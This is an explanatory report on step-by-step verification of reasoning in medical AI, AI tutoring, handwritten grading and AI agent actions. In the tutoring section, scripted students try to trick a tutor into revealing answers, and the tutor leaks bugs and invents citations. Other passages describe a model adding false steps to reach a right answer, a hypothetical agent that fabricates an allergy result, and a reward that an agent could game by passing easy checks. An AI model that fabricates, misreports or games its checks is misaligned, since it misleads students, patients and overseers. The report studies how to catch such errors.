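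Models then inserted one or more errors, drawn from 14 types, into each trace. A program compared the altered trace with the original to find which steps had changed, and 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct trace and a faulty one. It contains 113,910 labelled steps. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. The first is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that are flagged and the share of flagged steps that are wrong. The second is calculated the same way for correct steps.

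Of the 20 general and medical models that the researchers prompted to judge steps, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 75.4 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7 percent. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on the training questions, and it scored 86.6 percent. It flagged the first error in 92.3 percent of the faulty traces, or 89.0 percent if traces with an earlier false alarm don't count.

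The PRM had an advantage because it was trained on errors planted in the same way as those in the test. It caught 81 percent of wrong steps in traces written by experts and 69 percent in traces written by models, which are closer to what it would check in a hospital.

The prompted scores date from 2026, but the models are already a few versions old. GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-6.2 Astra tested in *Humanity's First Exam*, and newer models may well find more errors. Bhatt and Zitnik's results for GPT-5.6-Sol don't show whether they do, because they measure how well the model answers guideline questions, not how well it checks someone else's reasoning.

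Asking a model to judge the same trace repeatedly made little difference. The researchers had four leading models judge each trace five times on 800 of the questions, then pooled the verdicts. No score rose by more than 0.9 points. Errors that leave the final answer unchanged may be harder to find. GPT-5.4 scored 72.8 on 700 difficult questions with such errors, all of low severity by the researchers' formula.

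### A high catch rate can mean very little

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, caught more wrong steps than GPT-5.4 because it flagged almost every step as wrong. The table gives results for the faulty traces.

| Checker | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
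| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| PRM trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |

A checker that accepted every step would score 38.5, so QwQ-32B was hardly better than no checker. At these rates, in a 100-step trace with one wrong step, QwQ-32B would flag about 83 of the 99 correct steps, Med-PRM about 60, GPT-5.4 about 25, and the trained PRM about 5. A doctor who had to check 60 false alarms would save little time and would probably learn to ignore the flags.

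The trained PRM may do even better on sound reasoning. Only 2.0 percent of wholly correct traces contained a false alarm, whereas about a third would have if the PRM had wrongly flagged correct steps at the same 4.8 percent rate in all traces. Most of its false alarms therefore fell in traces that contained an error and would merit a second look anyway.

Zheng and colleagues gave Med-PRM the question and the trace in the same format as their own PRM, which has no place for the retrieved documents Med-PRM was designed to use. It might raise fewer false alarms with those documents. Its many false alarms also matter less in a system like MAPLE, which only has to rank traces against each other, than in a clinic where someone has to spend time on each flag.

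A checker can be good at finding errors without being good at choosing answers. When the trained PRM picked the best of 64 traces for each exam question, it did worse than a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by its scores helped slightly, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

The trained PRM's overall result hides large differences between types of error. The table shows how many wrong steps of each type it flagged.

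| Error | How the builders plant it | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Alter a number | 97.5% |
| Dismissed alternatives | Treat one acceptable option as the only one | 96.8% |
| Distraction | Insert a misleading detail | 95.5% |
| Redundancy | Insert a needless step | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | Use the conclusion as a premise | 91.5% |
| Invented information | Fabricate a finding | 86.4% |
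| Overconfidence | Insert an overconfident claim | 86.3% |
| Narrow diagnosis | Leave out other possible diseases | 84.9% |
| Wrong context | Ignore the patient's circumstances | 81.0% |
| Wrong sequence | Reverse the order of events or causes | 73.6% |
| Contradiction | Contradict another step | 71.3% |
| Missed safety check | Remove the check | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | Replace a true fact | 67.2% |
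| Missing prerequisite | Delete a necessary step | 53.4% |

A checker can find a dose that is a thousand times too high in the text of the trace. To notice a missing allergy check, however, the checker has to know that the drug calls for one and that nothing elsewhere in the trace has already dealt with it.

The pattern doesn't always hold. The PRM caught most cases where the reasoning left out other possible diseases, perhaps because a step that considers only one diagnosis looks incomplete. It missed a third of the false medical facts. A false fact can read as smoothly as a true one, and the PRM had no documents to check it against. Both kinds of error depend on knowledge that the trace doesn't contain, which is a good reason to combine this kind of training with retrieval.

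Real omissions may be even harder to detect, because every omission in the benchmark had to leave some change in the remaining text. The labelling program marked only steps that were new or reworded, and it discarded any trace that had none. A trace with one line deleted and everything else intact would therefore never have reached the physicians.

Training a PRM on more examples of an error helps it catch that error. The researchers trained one PRM without any traces that contained missed safety checks and another with most of those traces, keeping the total amount of data the same. The second PRM caught 20 percentage points more of the missed safety checks. The same experiment with missing prerequisites gave a gain of 7 points. False alarms on correct traces rose by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively. The overall score, PRMScore, barely moved in either case, so a developer who watched only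 that score would have concluded that the examples hardly mattered.

Training a checker to catch omissions has a limit, because no trace mentions every precaution and a checker that demanded them all would flag every trace. A fixed rule may work better for common and dangerous omissions. *Beyond Outcome Verification* used rules to check the steps of a model that assesses the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines define the criteria precisely. Models trained this way had F1 scores up to 6.5 percent higher than models rewarded only for the final verdict. A hospital could write a similar rule that blocks any contrast scan without a recent creatinine result, but someone would have to think of each omission in advance.

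### Checking a trace against the wrong patient

The trained PRM's verdicts seem to depend surprisingly little on the patient. Zheng's team replaced each question with one about something else, usually another patient, and left the reasoning unchanged. The PRM's verdict stayed the same on 96.7 percent of steps.

Some steps state general medical facts that are true for any patient. But many refer to the patient's age, symptoms or test results, and a checker that compared them with the new case should have rejected them. Even for steps that had ignored the patient's circumstances, the verdict stayed the same 96.6 percent of the time. Those steps could easily be wrong for the new patient too, so how rarely the PRM changed its verdicts overall is more informative.

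The wording of a step may reveal a planted error. The researchers trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and showed it each step alone, without the question. On a set of correct and wrong steps matched for length and position, it had a PRMScore of 67.6. The PRM may rely on similar clues, which would help explain how it caught 86 percent of invented findings while making little use of the case. If so, it could do much worse on findings that a model invents on its own, in its usual style.

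Properly checking the invented AFP value would require searching a real patient record, which none of the checkers described here does. A benchmark case is a few paragraphs long, but a real record can run to hundreds of pages, and an AFP result might be in a scanned letter from another hospital.

### Between medicine and mathematics

Zheng and colleagues found that PRMs trained on mathematics, which a school or hospital might hope to use because many already exist, do poorly on medical reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best of them at finding mathematical errors, flagged only 31.7 percent of the wrong clinical steps. The version trained on OpenAI's human labels flagged 4.7 percent and accepted nearly everything else.

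Transfer from medicine to mathematics was much better. The medical PRM was trained without mathematical step labels, yet it scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error in a mathematical trace. The PRM trained on human labels for mathematics scored about the same, at 56.5. Before its medical training, the medical PRM scored 10.8.

One plausible reason is that clinical reasoning can go wrong in most of the ways that mathematics can, including bad arithmetic, contradictions and circular arguments, but also in ways specific to medicine, such as omitting an allergy check. But the result depends heavily on the underlying model. When the researchers gave the same medical training to a Llama model, it scored slightly higher on medicine, at 87.2, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. The training may have taught the first model how to report mathematical errors that it could already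 recognise.

### What the physicians added

The physicians who reviewed the machine's work also judged the original reasoning to be wrong in 12.2 percent of cases, before anyone had planted an error in it. They found fault with 17.7 percent of the traces written by experts but only 5.3 percent of those written by models. A second physician checked nearly every review and corrected 17.1 percent of them.

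The physicians' review of the training data improved the PRM. Across three training runs, a PRM trained on reviewed data caught 76.7 percent of wrong steps, compared with 70.1 percent for one trained on unreviewed data. It raised false alarms on 2.1 percent of correct traces, compared with 5.6 percent. The physicians also reviewed the test set, so part of the gain could come from the PRM learning their particular standards. But the drop in both misses and false alarms suggests that their review improved the labels.

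To measure agreement, the researchers had two physicians label each of 1,000 faulty traces independently. They agreed on 84.7 percent of steps. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce, which here was about 50.5 percent:

κ = (0.847 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.69.

By convention this counts as substantial agreement, though the two physicians still differed on about one step in seven. Even this level of agreement may be too high, because both physicians saw the same proposed labels from the system, and any label a physician accepted counted as her own. Two reviewers who accepted every proposed label would have agreed perfectly. The 1,000 traces also came only from the expert-written group, so nobody knows whether physicians agree as well about reasoning written by models.

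The benchmark covers only English text, without images or tables of laboratory results, and its planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own. Zheng and colleagues suggest that physicians label naturally occurring errors to check this. Severity is also hard to study with this data, because the grades came from a formula rather than from physicians' ratings of harm, and 97 percent of the faulty test traces were graded major or critical.

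The main limitation is that the test excludes many cases where physicians and models disagreed. When a physician corrected the reasoning or the labels, three language models voted on whether the correction was justified, and the researchers kept the case only if at least two agreed that it was. They dropped 1,600 cases this way, more than a tenth of those reviewed. Some of the physicians were no doubt mistaken or too strict. But the filter would also have removed any case where a physician caught a real error that most of the models couldn't recognise, and hospitals need overseers who can catch such errors. GPT-5.4 was one of the voters, so it helped select the cases on which it scored 75.4.

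## Checking the steps of students and AI tutors

An AI tutor has to judge whether each step of a student's working is right. It then writes its own explanation, diagnosis or hint, which can also be wrong.

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 and writes:

1. 3x − 2 = 12
2. 3x = 14
3. x = 14/3

She multiplied the x by 3 but not the 2. The first line should be 3x − 6 = 12, which leads to x = 6. A tutor that accepts her first line will probably encourage her to add 2 to both sides, which leads to x = 14/3. A tutor that notices the wrong answer but places the error in step 2 will tell her to redo an addition that she did correctly. Either reply could be clear and friendly, and a checker that read only the reply might pass it.

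A tutor that finds the student's error could still reply badly, by telling her to multiply the 12 by 3 as well or by giving her the answer.

### Four ways to check a student's solution

In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) used one model, the verifier, to check the student's solution and another to write the tutor's reply using the verifier's findings. The table shows what each of their four kinds of verifier should report about the student above.

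| Verifier | Correct report |
|---|---|
| Whole solution | Wrong |
| First wrong step | Step 1 |
| Error description | In step 1, the student multiplied x by 3 but not the 2 |
| Step alignment | No steps match; 3x − 6 = 12, 3x = 18 and x = 6 are missing |

Step alignment compares the student's work with a reference solution. A program turns each step into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar text get similar lists. It then pairs the two sets of steps in order, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity and leaving steps without a match unpaired. The version that worked best counted two steps as a match if their similarity was at least 0.9.

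This method could easily fail on the example, because 3x − 2 = 12 and 3x − 6 = 12 differ by one character. If the program scored their similarity at 0.95, it would report the student's mistake as a match. Even on word problems, where steps contain more text to compare, its pairings were right only 61 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent with random similarity scores.

To test the verifiers, Daheim and colleagues had teachers mark the first wrong step in 1,002 solutions to grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions. It attempted each problem 50 times, and the researchers used its most common wrong solution. Real pupils skip steps and use odd notation, so their work may be harder to check.

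GPT-3.5 judged whole solutions poorly without a reference solution, with an F1 score of 0.59. With a reference it scored 0.97, probably because it could compare the final answers. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and a reference raised GPT-3.5's score only from 0.42 to 0.61. The best model tested, Llama3-70B, reached 0.70 on this task with a reference. It did better at describing errors in words, and teachers judged 82 percent of its descriptions correct.

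Four teachers then rated replies in 40 tutoring conversations. The table shows the percentage of GPT-3.5's replies that met each criterion, with human tutors' replies for comparison.

| What the tutor received | Identifies the cause | Factually correct | Helps without giving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier report | 30.0 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| Broad error category, such as "careless" | 27.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
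| Error description | 57.5 | 62.5 | 45.0 |
| Step alignment | 57.5 | 60.0 | 27.5 |
| Human tutor's reply | 35.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |

A specific report of the error made the replies much better, but a broad category did not. The low scores for human tutors are odd, though the teachers often disagreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was between 0.13 and 0.25), and the criteria may not suit human replies. *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn's review of research on tutoring, describes a study in which tutors directly acknowledged only 24 percent of students' errors. Tutors often prefer to pause or ask a question that lets the student find the mistake.

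A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a wrong reply. When Llama3-70B described the error correctly, teachers judged 71 percent of its replies factually correct, compared with 33 percent when it described the error wrongly. For GPT-3.5, the figure was 62.5 percent in both cases, so the effect may vary between models, although 40 conversations are too few to be sure. Both models are old, and current ones would probably misdiagnose far fewer of these simple problems.

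### When a valid method does not match the reference

Another student solves 3(x − 2) = 12 in an unusual way:

1. 3(x − 2) − 12 = 0
2. 3(x − 6) = 0
3. x = 6

The student moved the 12 to the left and took out a factor of 3. Every step is valid, and a verifier that judges the whole solution should pass it because the answer is right. But step alignment would match only his last line to the reference solution. It would probably report two missing steps and two extra ones, and the tutor might then tell him that he forgot to expand the bracket. A model looking for the first wrong step could also mark step 1 as wrong. Correct answers in an unexpected form were marked wrong under Benny's answer key, and correct methods can be marked wrong in the same way when they are compared with a reference solution.

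Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, describe a similar mismatch in the word problems. One solution uses an unknown x and takes six steps, while the reference takes three and never mentions x. They have a model rewrite the reference to follow the student's method and correct only the errors. For the student with 14/3, the rewritten solution would be 3x − 6 = 12, 3x = 18 and x = 6, while the unusual solution would stay as it is.

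The table shows how often each model then found the first wrong step in the 1,002 solutions. Random guessing would succeed 18 percent of the time.

| Model | No reference | Reference | Rewritten reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model for tutoring | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

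Rewriting helped the weaker general model most, but it made Qwen2.5-72B-Math much worse because that model often left the student's error in place and added false steps later to reach the right answer. In the algebra example, it might keep 3x − 2 = 12 and still finish with x = 6. All the solutions in this test were wrong, so the results don't show how often a verifier rejects a valid method.

In *SMRC*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also try to preserve the student's approach. They score a correction on whether it reaches the right answer and on how many of the student's correct steps it keeps. If the second student had made a mistake at the end and written x = −6, replacing all his work with the textbook solution would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

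### Solving a problem and finding someone else's error

Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link, across the models they tested, between solving a problem and locating the error in a student's attempt at it. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, for example, could solve problems well and still fail to find the student's mistake.

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, found a much stronger link. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, GPT-5 assessed 70.5 percent of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself and 24.6 percent when it had not.

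The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues included both correct and wrong solutions, and their models were far better at recognising the correct ones. An easy problem is more likely to have a correct solution in the test set, and the model is also more likely to solve it. Some of the 46-point gap could therefore come from the mix of problems.

Their models also scored no more than 10 percent at finding the first error in wrong solutions, which probably understates their ability. In one case, GPT-4 described the same mistake as the human annotator but gave a step number one too high, so its answer counted as wrong.

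Across models, solving ability does seem to help with grading. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), models that solved more physics problems also made smaller errors when grading imperfect handwritten solutions.

### Partial credit for handwritten work

The same physics study found that several models made almost no errors when grading perfect solutions but much larger errors on imperfect ones, which need partial credit. A test made up mostly of correct work would therefore overstate a grader's accuracy.

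The largest recent test of partial credit used 1,752 handwritten papers from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, broke each question into yes-or-no criteria worth a fixed number of points. The model judged each criterion from an image of the answer, and ordinary code added up the points. In one example, from a question worth 8 points, the student reached cos²(2x) = 1/3 but took only the positive square root. The model withheld the 2 points for the negative root and awarded the other 6.

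The model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave total scores close to the human graders', differing by an average of 4.7 to 7.1 percent of the maximum, depending on the exam. It agreed with them on whether a student had passed for 85 to 92 percent of papers. Agreement was lowest in trigonometry, where it disagreed with them on 65 of the 442 students. Nearly all the disagreements across the exams, however, involved borderline papers.

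Some disagreements were due to human error, including a few cases where a grader had clicked the wrong box and given full marks to a blank answer. On the other hand, Schaus and Ronval compared total scores rather than individual criteria, so a point wrongly given could cancel out a point wrongly withheld. A cheaper open model, GLM 5.3 Flash, gave too many points for long calculations because it tended to accept steps that merely resembled the right formula. On the calculus exam, its scores averaged 4.85 points out of 50 higher than the human graders' scores.

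The researchers graded the geometry exam four times to see whether the results were stable. All four runs gave the same result for 97 percent of the individual judgements, but on two criteria for a written proof, the results matched for only 88 and 92 percent of students. Twenty-three of the 435 students passed in some runs and failed in others.

The wording of a criterion also affects the grade. The first algebra student loses the point if the criterion is "obtains x = 6", but earns it if the criterion is "divides both sides by the coefficient of x", because she did that correctly after her mistake. Schaus and Ronval told the model to accept equivalent methods and checked the wording on four or five papers per question before grading the rest.

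In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what graders get wrong. They collected 1,334 handwritten homework solutions from a university course on electric circuits. One model transcribed the handwriting and GPT-5.1 graded the transcript. The table shows how often each grader agreed with an expert on 513 of the solutions.

| Grader | Whether there is any mistake | Type of mistake | Exact points deducted |
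|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate teaching assistant | 83.6% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with a transcript by Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 87.9% | 78.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with an expert-checked transcript | 89.5% | 78.4% | 74.5% |

GPT-5.1 was better than the teaching assistant at telling whether a solution contained a mistake, but worse at identifying the type of mistake, which is what a student needs to know. Giving the model a perfect transcript hardly helped, so most of the remaining disagreement came from grading the solutions rather than reading them.

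Gemini 3 Pro Preview still misread something in 38 percent of the solutions it transcribed, but only 7.6 percent of its misreadings affected the grade. Misreadings could matter more in tutoring, because an AI tutor might ask the student about a line she never wrote.

The researchers also tested a second round of grading on the other 821 solutions. With GPT-5.1 as the transcriber, exact agreement rose from 67 to 76 percent, and a teaching assistant had to grade only 4.4 percent of solutions by hand. But the second round covered only solutions that had lost points in the first, so mistakes in solutions that had received full marks went unnoticed.

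Models trained for this work might do better, but few handwritten solutions have the detailed error labels needed to train them. *VEHME* (2025) uses synthetic examples to train a model that locates errors in handwritten mathematics.

### Exact checks

For some subjects, a program can decide whether a step is right, and the language model only has to explain the result. Algebra software can check a student's work on an equation by solving each line and comparing the solutions. The equation 3(x − 2) = 12 gives x = 6, while 3x − 2 = 12 gives x = 14/3, so the first student's error is in step 1. Her next two lines also give x = 14/3, so they add no new error. Every line of the unusual solution gives x = 6, so the software accepts it without a reference.

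This check compares only results, not the reasons for them. It would accept the work of the student who crossed out the sixes in 16/64, because 16/64 does equal 1/4. It would also accept a jump straight to x = 6 with no working. It can also reject a valid step, such as squaring both sides of x = 3 to get x² = 9, because the new equation has a second solution, −3.

The software also can't determine why a student went wrong. She may misunderstand brackets, or she may have been careless. The software can confirm that the step is wrong, but the language model's explanation that she forgot to multiply the 2 is still a guess. A program could test that guess by making the same mistake on the original equation and checking whether the result matches her line. Even a match wouldn't show whether she would make the mistake again.

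In programming courses, the system can run a student's code against tests. If the test is right, a failure shows that something is wrong with the code, but a pass shows only that the code works for the inputs tested. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules. But someone first has to translate the student's proof into the checker's language, and a model doing the translation might fill a gap in the student's proof without flagging it.

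### Hints that give too much away

An exact check can't determine whether a hint reveals too much. A tutor could ask the first student, "What does the 3 outside the bracket multiply?" or tell her, "You forgot to multiply the 2 by 3." Both are mathematically sound, but the second identifies the error for her. An exact check also can't determine whether the tone would discourage her, or whether the tutor should wait and let her discover the error by putting 14/3 back into the equation.

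How an AI tutor gives help can affect learning. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites a randomised trial with about a thousand secondary-school students. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice than students who never had one, but worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave guided hints also did better during practice, and they did not do worse on the exam.

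Pisan describes a tutor for two university programming courses, published in August 2026, that combines exact checks with limits on help. When the option to run student code is switched on, the system compiles the code and runs it against tests. The language model can explain the results but can't overrule them. Around the model is what Pisan calls a supervisor architecture, a set of separate components that control how much help each reply may give:

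- **Help limit.** Ordinary code sets a limit on an eight-level scale, from encouragement at the bottom to a full solution at the top. It uses the student's progress record and never reads her messages, so she can't talk it into raising the limit.
- **Code filter.** A program removes solution code from the tutor's draft.
- **Judge.** When a reply is risky, another model checks the draft against the limit. It doesn't see the student's message either. If the draft gives too much away, the tutor has to rewrite it.

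Pisan tested the system with scripted students. Some asked for honest help, and others demanded the answer or tried to trick the tutor. In the first run, the judge sent back 43 percent of the replies to honest requests. A stronger model audited the conversations and rated only 54 percent of replies to the difficult students as within the limit. The true figure was about 77 percent, because about half of the apparent violations were mistakes by the auditor, which did not have the course materials and treated genuine citations as unsupported.

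Later runs revealed subtler problems. The tutor stopped writing code for students but told them the exact bug in words, for example that they had used "less than or equal to" where they needed "less than". An instruction to base every claim on course materials led it to invent citations when it found nothing relevant. After several rounds of fixes, the judge sent back none of the replies to honest requests, and every reply to the difficult students stayed within the limit.

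Each run had only about two dozen messages, and Pisan used the scripted students both to find the faults and to test the fixes. Real students may find other ways to extract answers. The test measured whether the tutor withheld answers, not whether its diagnoses were right or anyone learned.

### Does checking steps improve learning?

The best evidence that step-by-step feedback helps students predates large language models. Step-based tutoring programs respond to each step of a student's work, while answer-based programs respond only to the final answer (du Boulay, 2015). VanLehn reviewed experiments on both kinds in 2011. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives the average gains over no tutoring as 0.79 standard deviations for human tutors, 0.76 for step-based programs and 0.31 for answer-based programs. If scores are normally distributed, a step-based program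 would move an average student to about the 78th percentile of untutored students, and an answer-based program to about the 62nd.

These averages come from different experiments, so the programs may have differed in other ways too. But a direct comparison by VanLehn, Milner and colleagues supports the same conclusion, as their step-based algebra tutor beat an answer-based one by 0.84 standard deviations. Kulik and Fletcher, in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching across 50 evaluations. The size of the gain depended heavily on whether researchers used their own tests or standardised ones.

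It isn't clear how detailed the feedback on each step needs to be. According to VanLehn, human tutors are good at noticing errors but rarely work out the misconceptions behind them. They mostly teach the correct method again, which seems to be enough for most students. Telling tutors about a student's misconceptions in detail usually doesn't make them more effective, but telling them which correct ideas the student hasn't mastered does. If the same is true of AI tutors, finding the wrong step may matter more than explaining exactly why the student got it wrong.

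Results from early tutoring programs may not carry over to language models. Experts wrote the rules for those programs by hand for narrow topics, so the programs were fairly reliable at checking the steps those rules covered. A language model can respond to almost anything a student writes, but it may reject a correct step or accept a wrong one.

There is little research on whether more accurate step checking by AI tutors leads to more learning. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of conversational tutors based on language models. Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only 10 measured how much people learned. Just one of the 10 tested whether students could apply what they had learned to new material or remember it later. The review doesn't count how many studies checked individual steps, so anywhere from none to 10 could link step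 checking to learning. Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can help students learn, but the benefit depends on how the tutor teaches, how much students engage with it and how researchers measure learning.

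## Checking the actions of AI agents

A wrong sentence in a reasoning trace does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an AI agent's wrong action, such as ordering the wrong drug or posting the wrong grade, can do harm before a checker finds it. Actions are also harder to judge than sentences. Whether an action is right often depends on what a record system or search engine returns, so the checker needs to see those results too. Some actions are exploratory, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing, and are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

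### One prescription, step by step

Suppose an agent has to prescribe an antibiotic for a woman with a chest infection. It reads her chart, looks up her allergies, chooses amoxicillin and a dose, and places the order.

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chart | Nothing to undo | It is her chart, and the values the agent reports match it |
| Check allergies | Nothing to undo | The search worked and returned her allergy list |
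| Choose the drug and dose | Yes, until the agent places the order | The drug is safe with her allergies, and the dose and unit are right for her |
| Place the order | Only until she takes the drug | Before: all of the above. After: the order is in the record |

A checker can review the first three steps at any time before the agent places the order, even all at once. The checker must review the order itself before the agent places it.

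Suppose the allergy search times out and the agent writes that the patient has no known allergies, but she is allergic to penicillin. The agent then orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The order looks ordinary, so a checker that sees only the order will probably pass it. To catch the error, the checker has to see that the search timed out.

Going back a few steps often doesn't rescue an agent that has gone wrong. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 95 percent of failed runs on general tool-use tasks were still unrecoverable after the agent went back one step, and 76 percent after four. They therefore trained a model to estimate, before each tool call, how likely that call is to lead to success. Because this estimate measures utility, it could favour skipping an allergy check if medication orders usually succeed without one.

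### Right, neutral and wrong steps

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested how well models judge the individual steps of an agent. Five models each attempted 200 tasks, which included web research, using software tools and handling customer requests. This produced 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps, and human annotators gave every step one of three labels:

- **+1**: the step is correct and moves the task forward.
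- **0**: the step is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as a search that fails through no fault of the agent.
- **−1**: the step is wrong or harmful. The agent might misread a result, invent evidence, break a rule or repeat a failed action without changing anything.

After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the prescription example, the search that timed out gets 0. The claim that the woman has no allergies gets −1, and so do the choice of amoxicillin and the order. Booking a chest X-ray would get its own label, because it doesn't depend on her allergies. If the agent then repeated the search, found the allergy and changed the drug, that step would earn +1. This holds even if she had already taken the first dose, because the label depends on whether the agent has corrected its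 error, not on whether the harm is reversible.

Two annotators labelled each trajectory, agreed on 89.1 percent of steps (κ = 0.767), and resolved the rest by discussion. They could see suggested labels from three models, which might have led both to the same mistakes. But the models' labels matched the final human labels on only 66.9 to 72.1 percent of steps, so the annotators evidently didn't just copy them. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1 percent of steps. The suggestions may have had some influence, but the labels seem fairly reliable. However, the annotators had computer science degrees, and labelling prescriptions would require clinicians.

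Of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as checkers, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning did best, though newer models may do better. It labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly. In 65.8 percent of trajectories, it found the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none, a measure called first-error accuracy. On the longest quarter of trajectories, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model.

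Step accuracy can make a checker look better than it is, because most steps are right. The published step counts imply that about 63 percent of steps were labelled +1, so a checker that approved every step would score about 63 percent. Eight of the 11 open models scored below that.

Fan and colleagues examined the best closed model and the best open one in detail, and both also labelled too many steps as correct (+1). The models had most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct. The researchers suggest this is because a neutral step's value often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses what a search found. Mistaking a fruitless search for a useful one does little harm in a clinic, but the same bias also leads checkers to approve steps that are wrong.

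The share of correct steps can also make a weak agent look better than it is. Suppose one agent takes three correct steps, makes a mistake and gives up, while another takes six correct steps, makes a mistake and then takes three more steps that count as wrong because they depend on it. The first agent has 75 percent of its steps right and the second has 60 percent, although the second got further. Fan and colleagues saw this with Qwen3-4B, which completed the fewest tasks of their five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks. Comparing where each agent first goes wrong avoids this problem.

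Step labels can still improve on judging the outcome alone. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode chose among eight attempts at each research task, it picked a successful one 56.6 percent of the time by judging outcomes, and 64.2 percent when it also used its step labels. The figure fell to 50.9 percent when it judged each step independently instead of carrying errors forward. The same model without extended reasoning did slightly better when it judged steps independently, so carrying errors forward may help only checkers that can work out which later steps depend on an error.

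### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests checkers on a narrower task. In each of 984 cases, the checker sees the history of a run and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. It has to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

In one case, a user wants to copy files into a backup folder. The copying tool works only on files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. The wrong action is to try to copy the files straight away, which fits the user's request but skips a step the tool requires, much like ordering a drug before checking the patient's allergies.

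Some of the wrong actions came from a model that departed from a correct run at a single step. For others, Li and colleagues let a model attempt the whole task, and a second model found the first error in each failed run and proposed a correction. As with students' solutions, a departure from the reference run isn't always a mistake, so they had three models vet each pair, and people checked some of the disputed pairs. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises agent tests that compare runs with a single path.

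A small checker that the team trained on such pairs scored highest, at 78.6 percent. The best general model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 75.1 percent, and three PRMs trained on mathematics scored only 51 to 53 percent. The trained checker's lead came entirely from one of the four groups of tasks, where it scored 86.4 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.9 percent. Its training had included other cases from that group. On the two groups not in its training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7 and 20 points higher.

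The general models' low scores on that one group are odd because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5, which both scored below 50 percent, had helped to vet the pairs. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the models may have agreed too readily when the researchers asked whether the supposedly correct action was better.

The format also makes the task easier than checking a real order, where a hospital's checker would usually see one proposed prescription with no correct alternative beside it. The test cannot measure how often a checker raises a false alarm.

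### Checking what a run produces

Some of an agent's work can be checked with fixed rules. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, November 2026) describes a verifier that checks the intermediate products of a run, which the paper calls artifacts, such as an equation, a citation or a version of a program. The rules test whether the equation holds, whether the cited passage is in the source, or whether the program passes its tests again. The step that produced the artifact gets the credit.

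During training, the agent's total reward is

R = wE + (1 − w)P,

where E is the score for the final answer, P is the combined score for the artifacts, and both lie between 0 and 1. The weight w starts at 1, so that only the answer counts, and later varies at random between 0 and 1. If w is 0.6, a correct answer with half the artifact score earns 0.8, and a wrong answer with the full artifact score earns 0.4. GUIDER, the method for training models on clinical guidelines, would give the wrong answer nothing. Xu's agent can therefore learn from sound work in a failed run, but it can also earn something for passing easy checks that don't help with the task.

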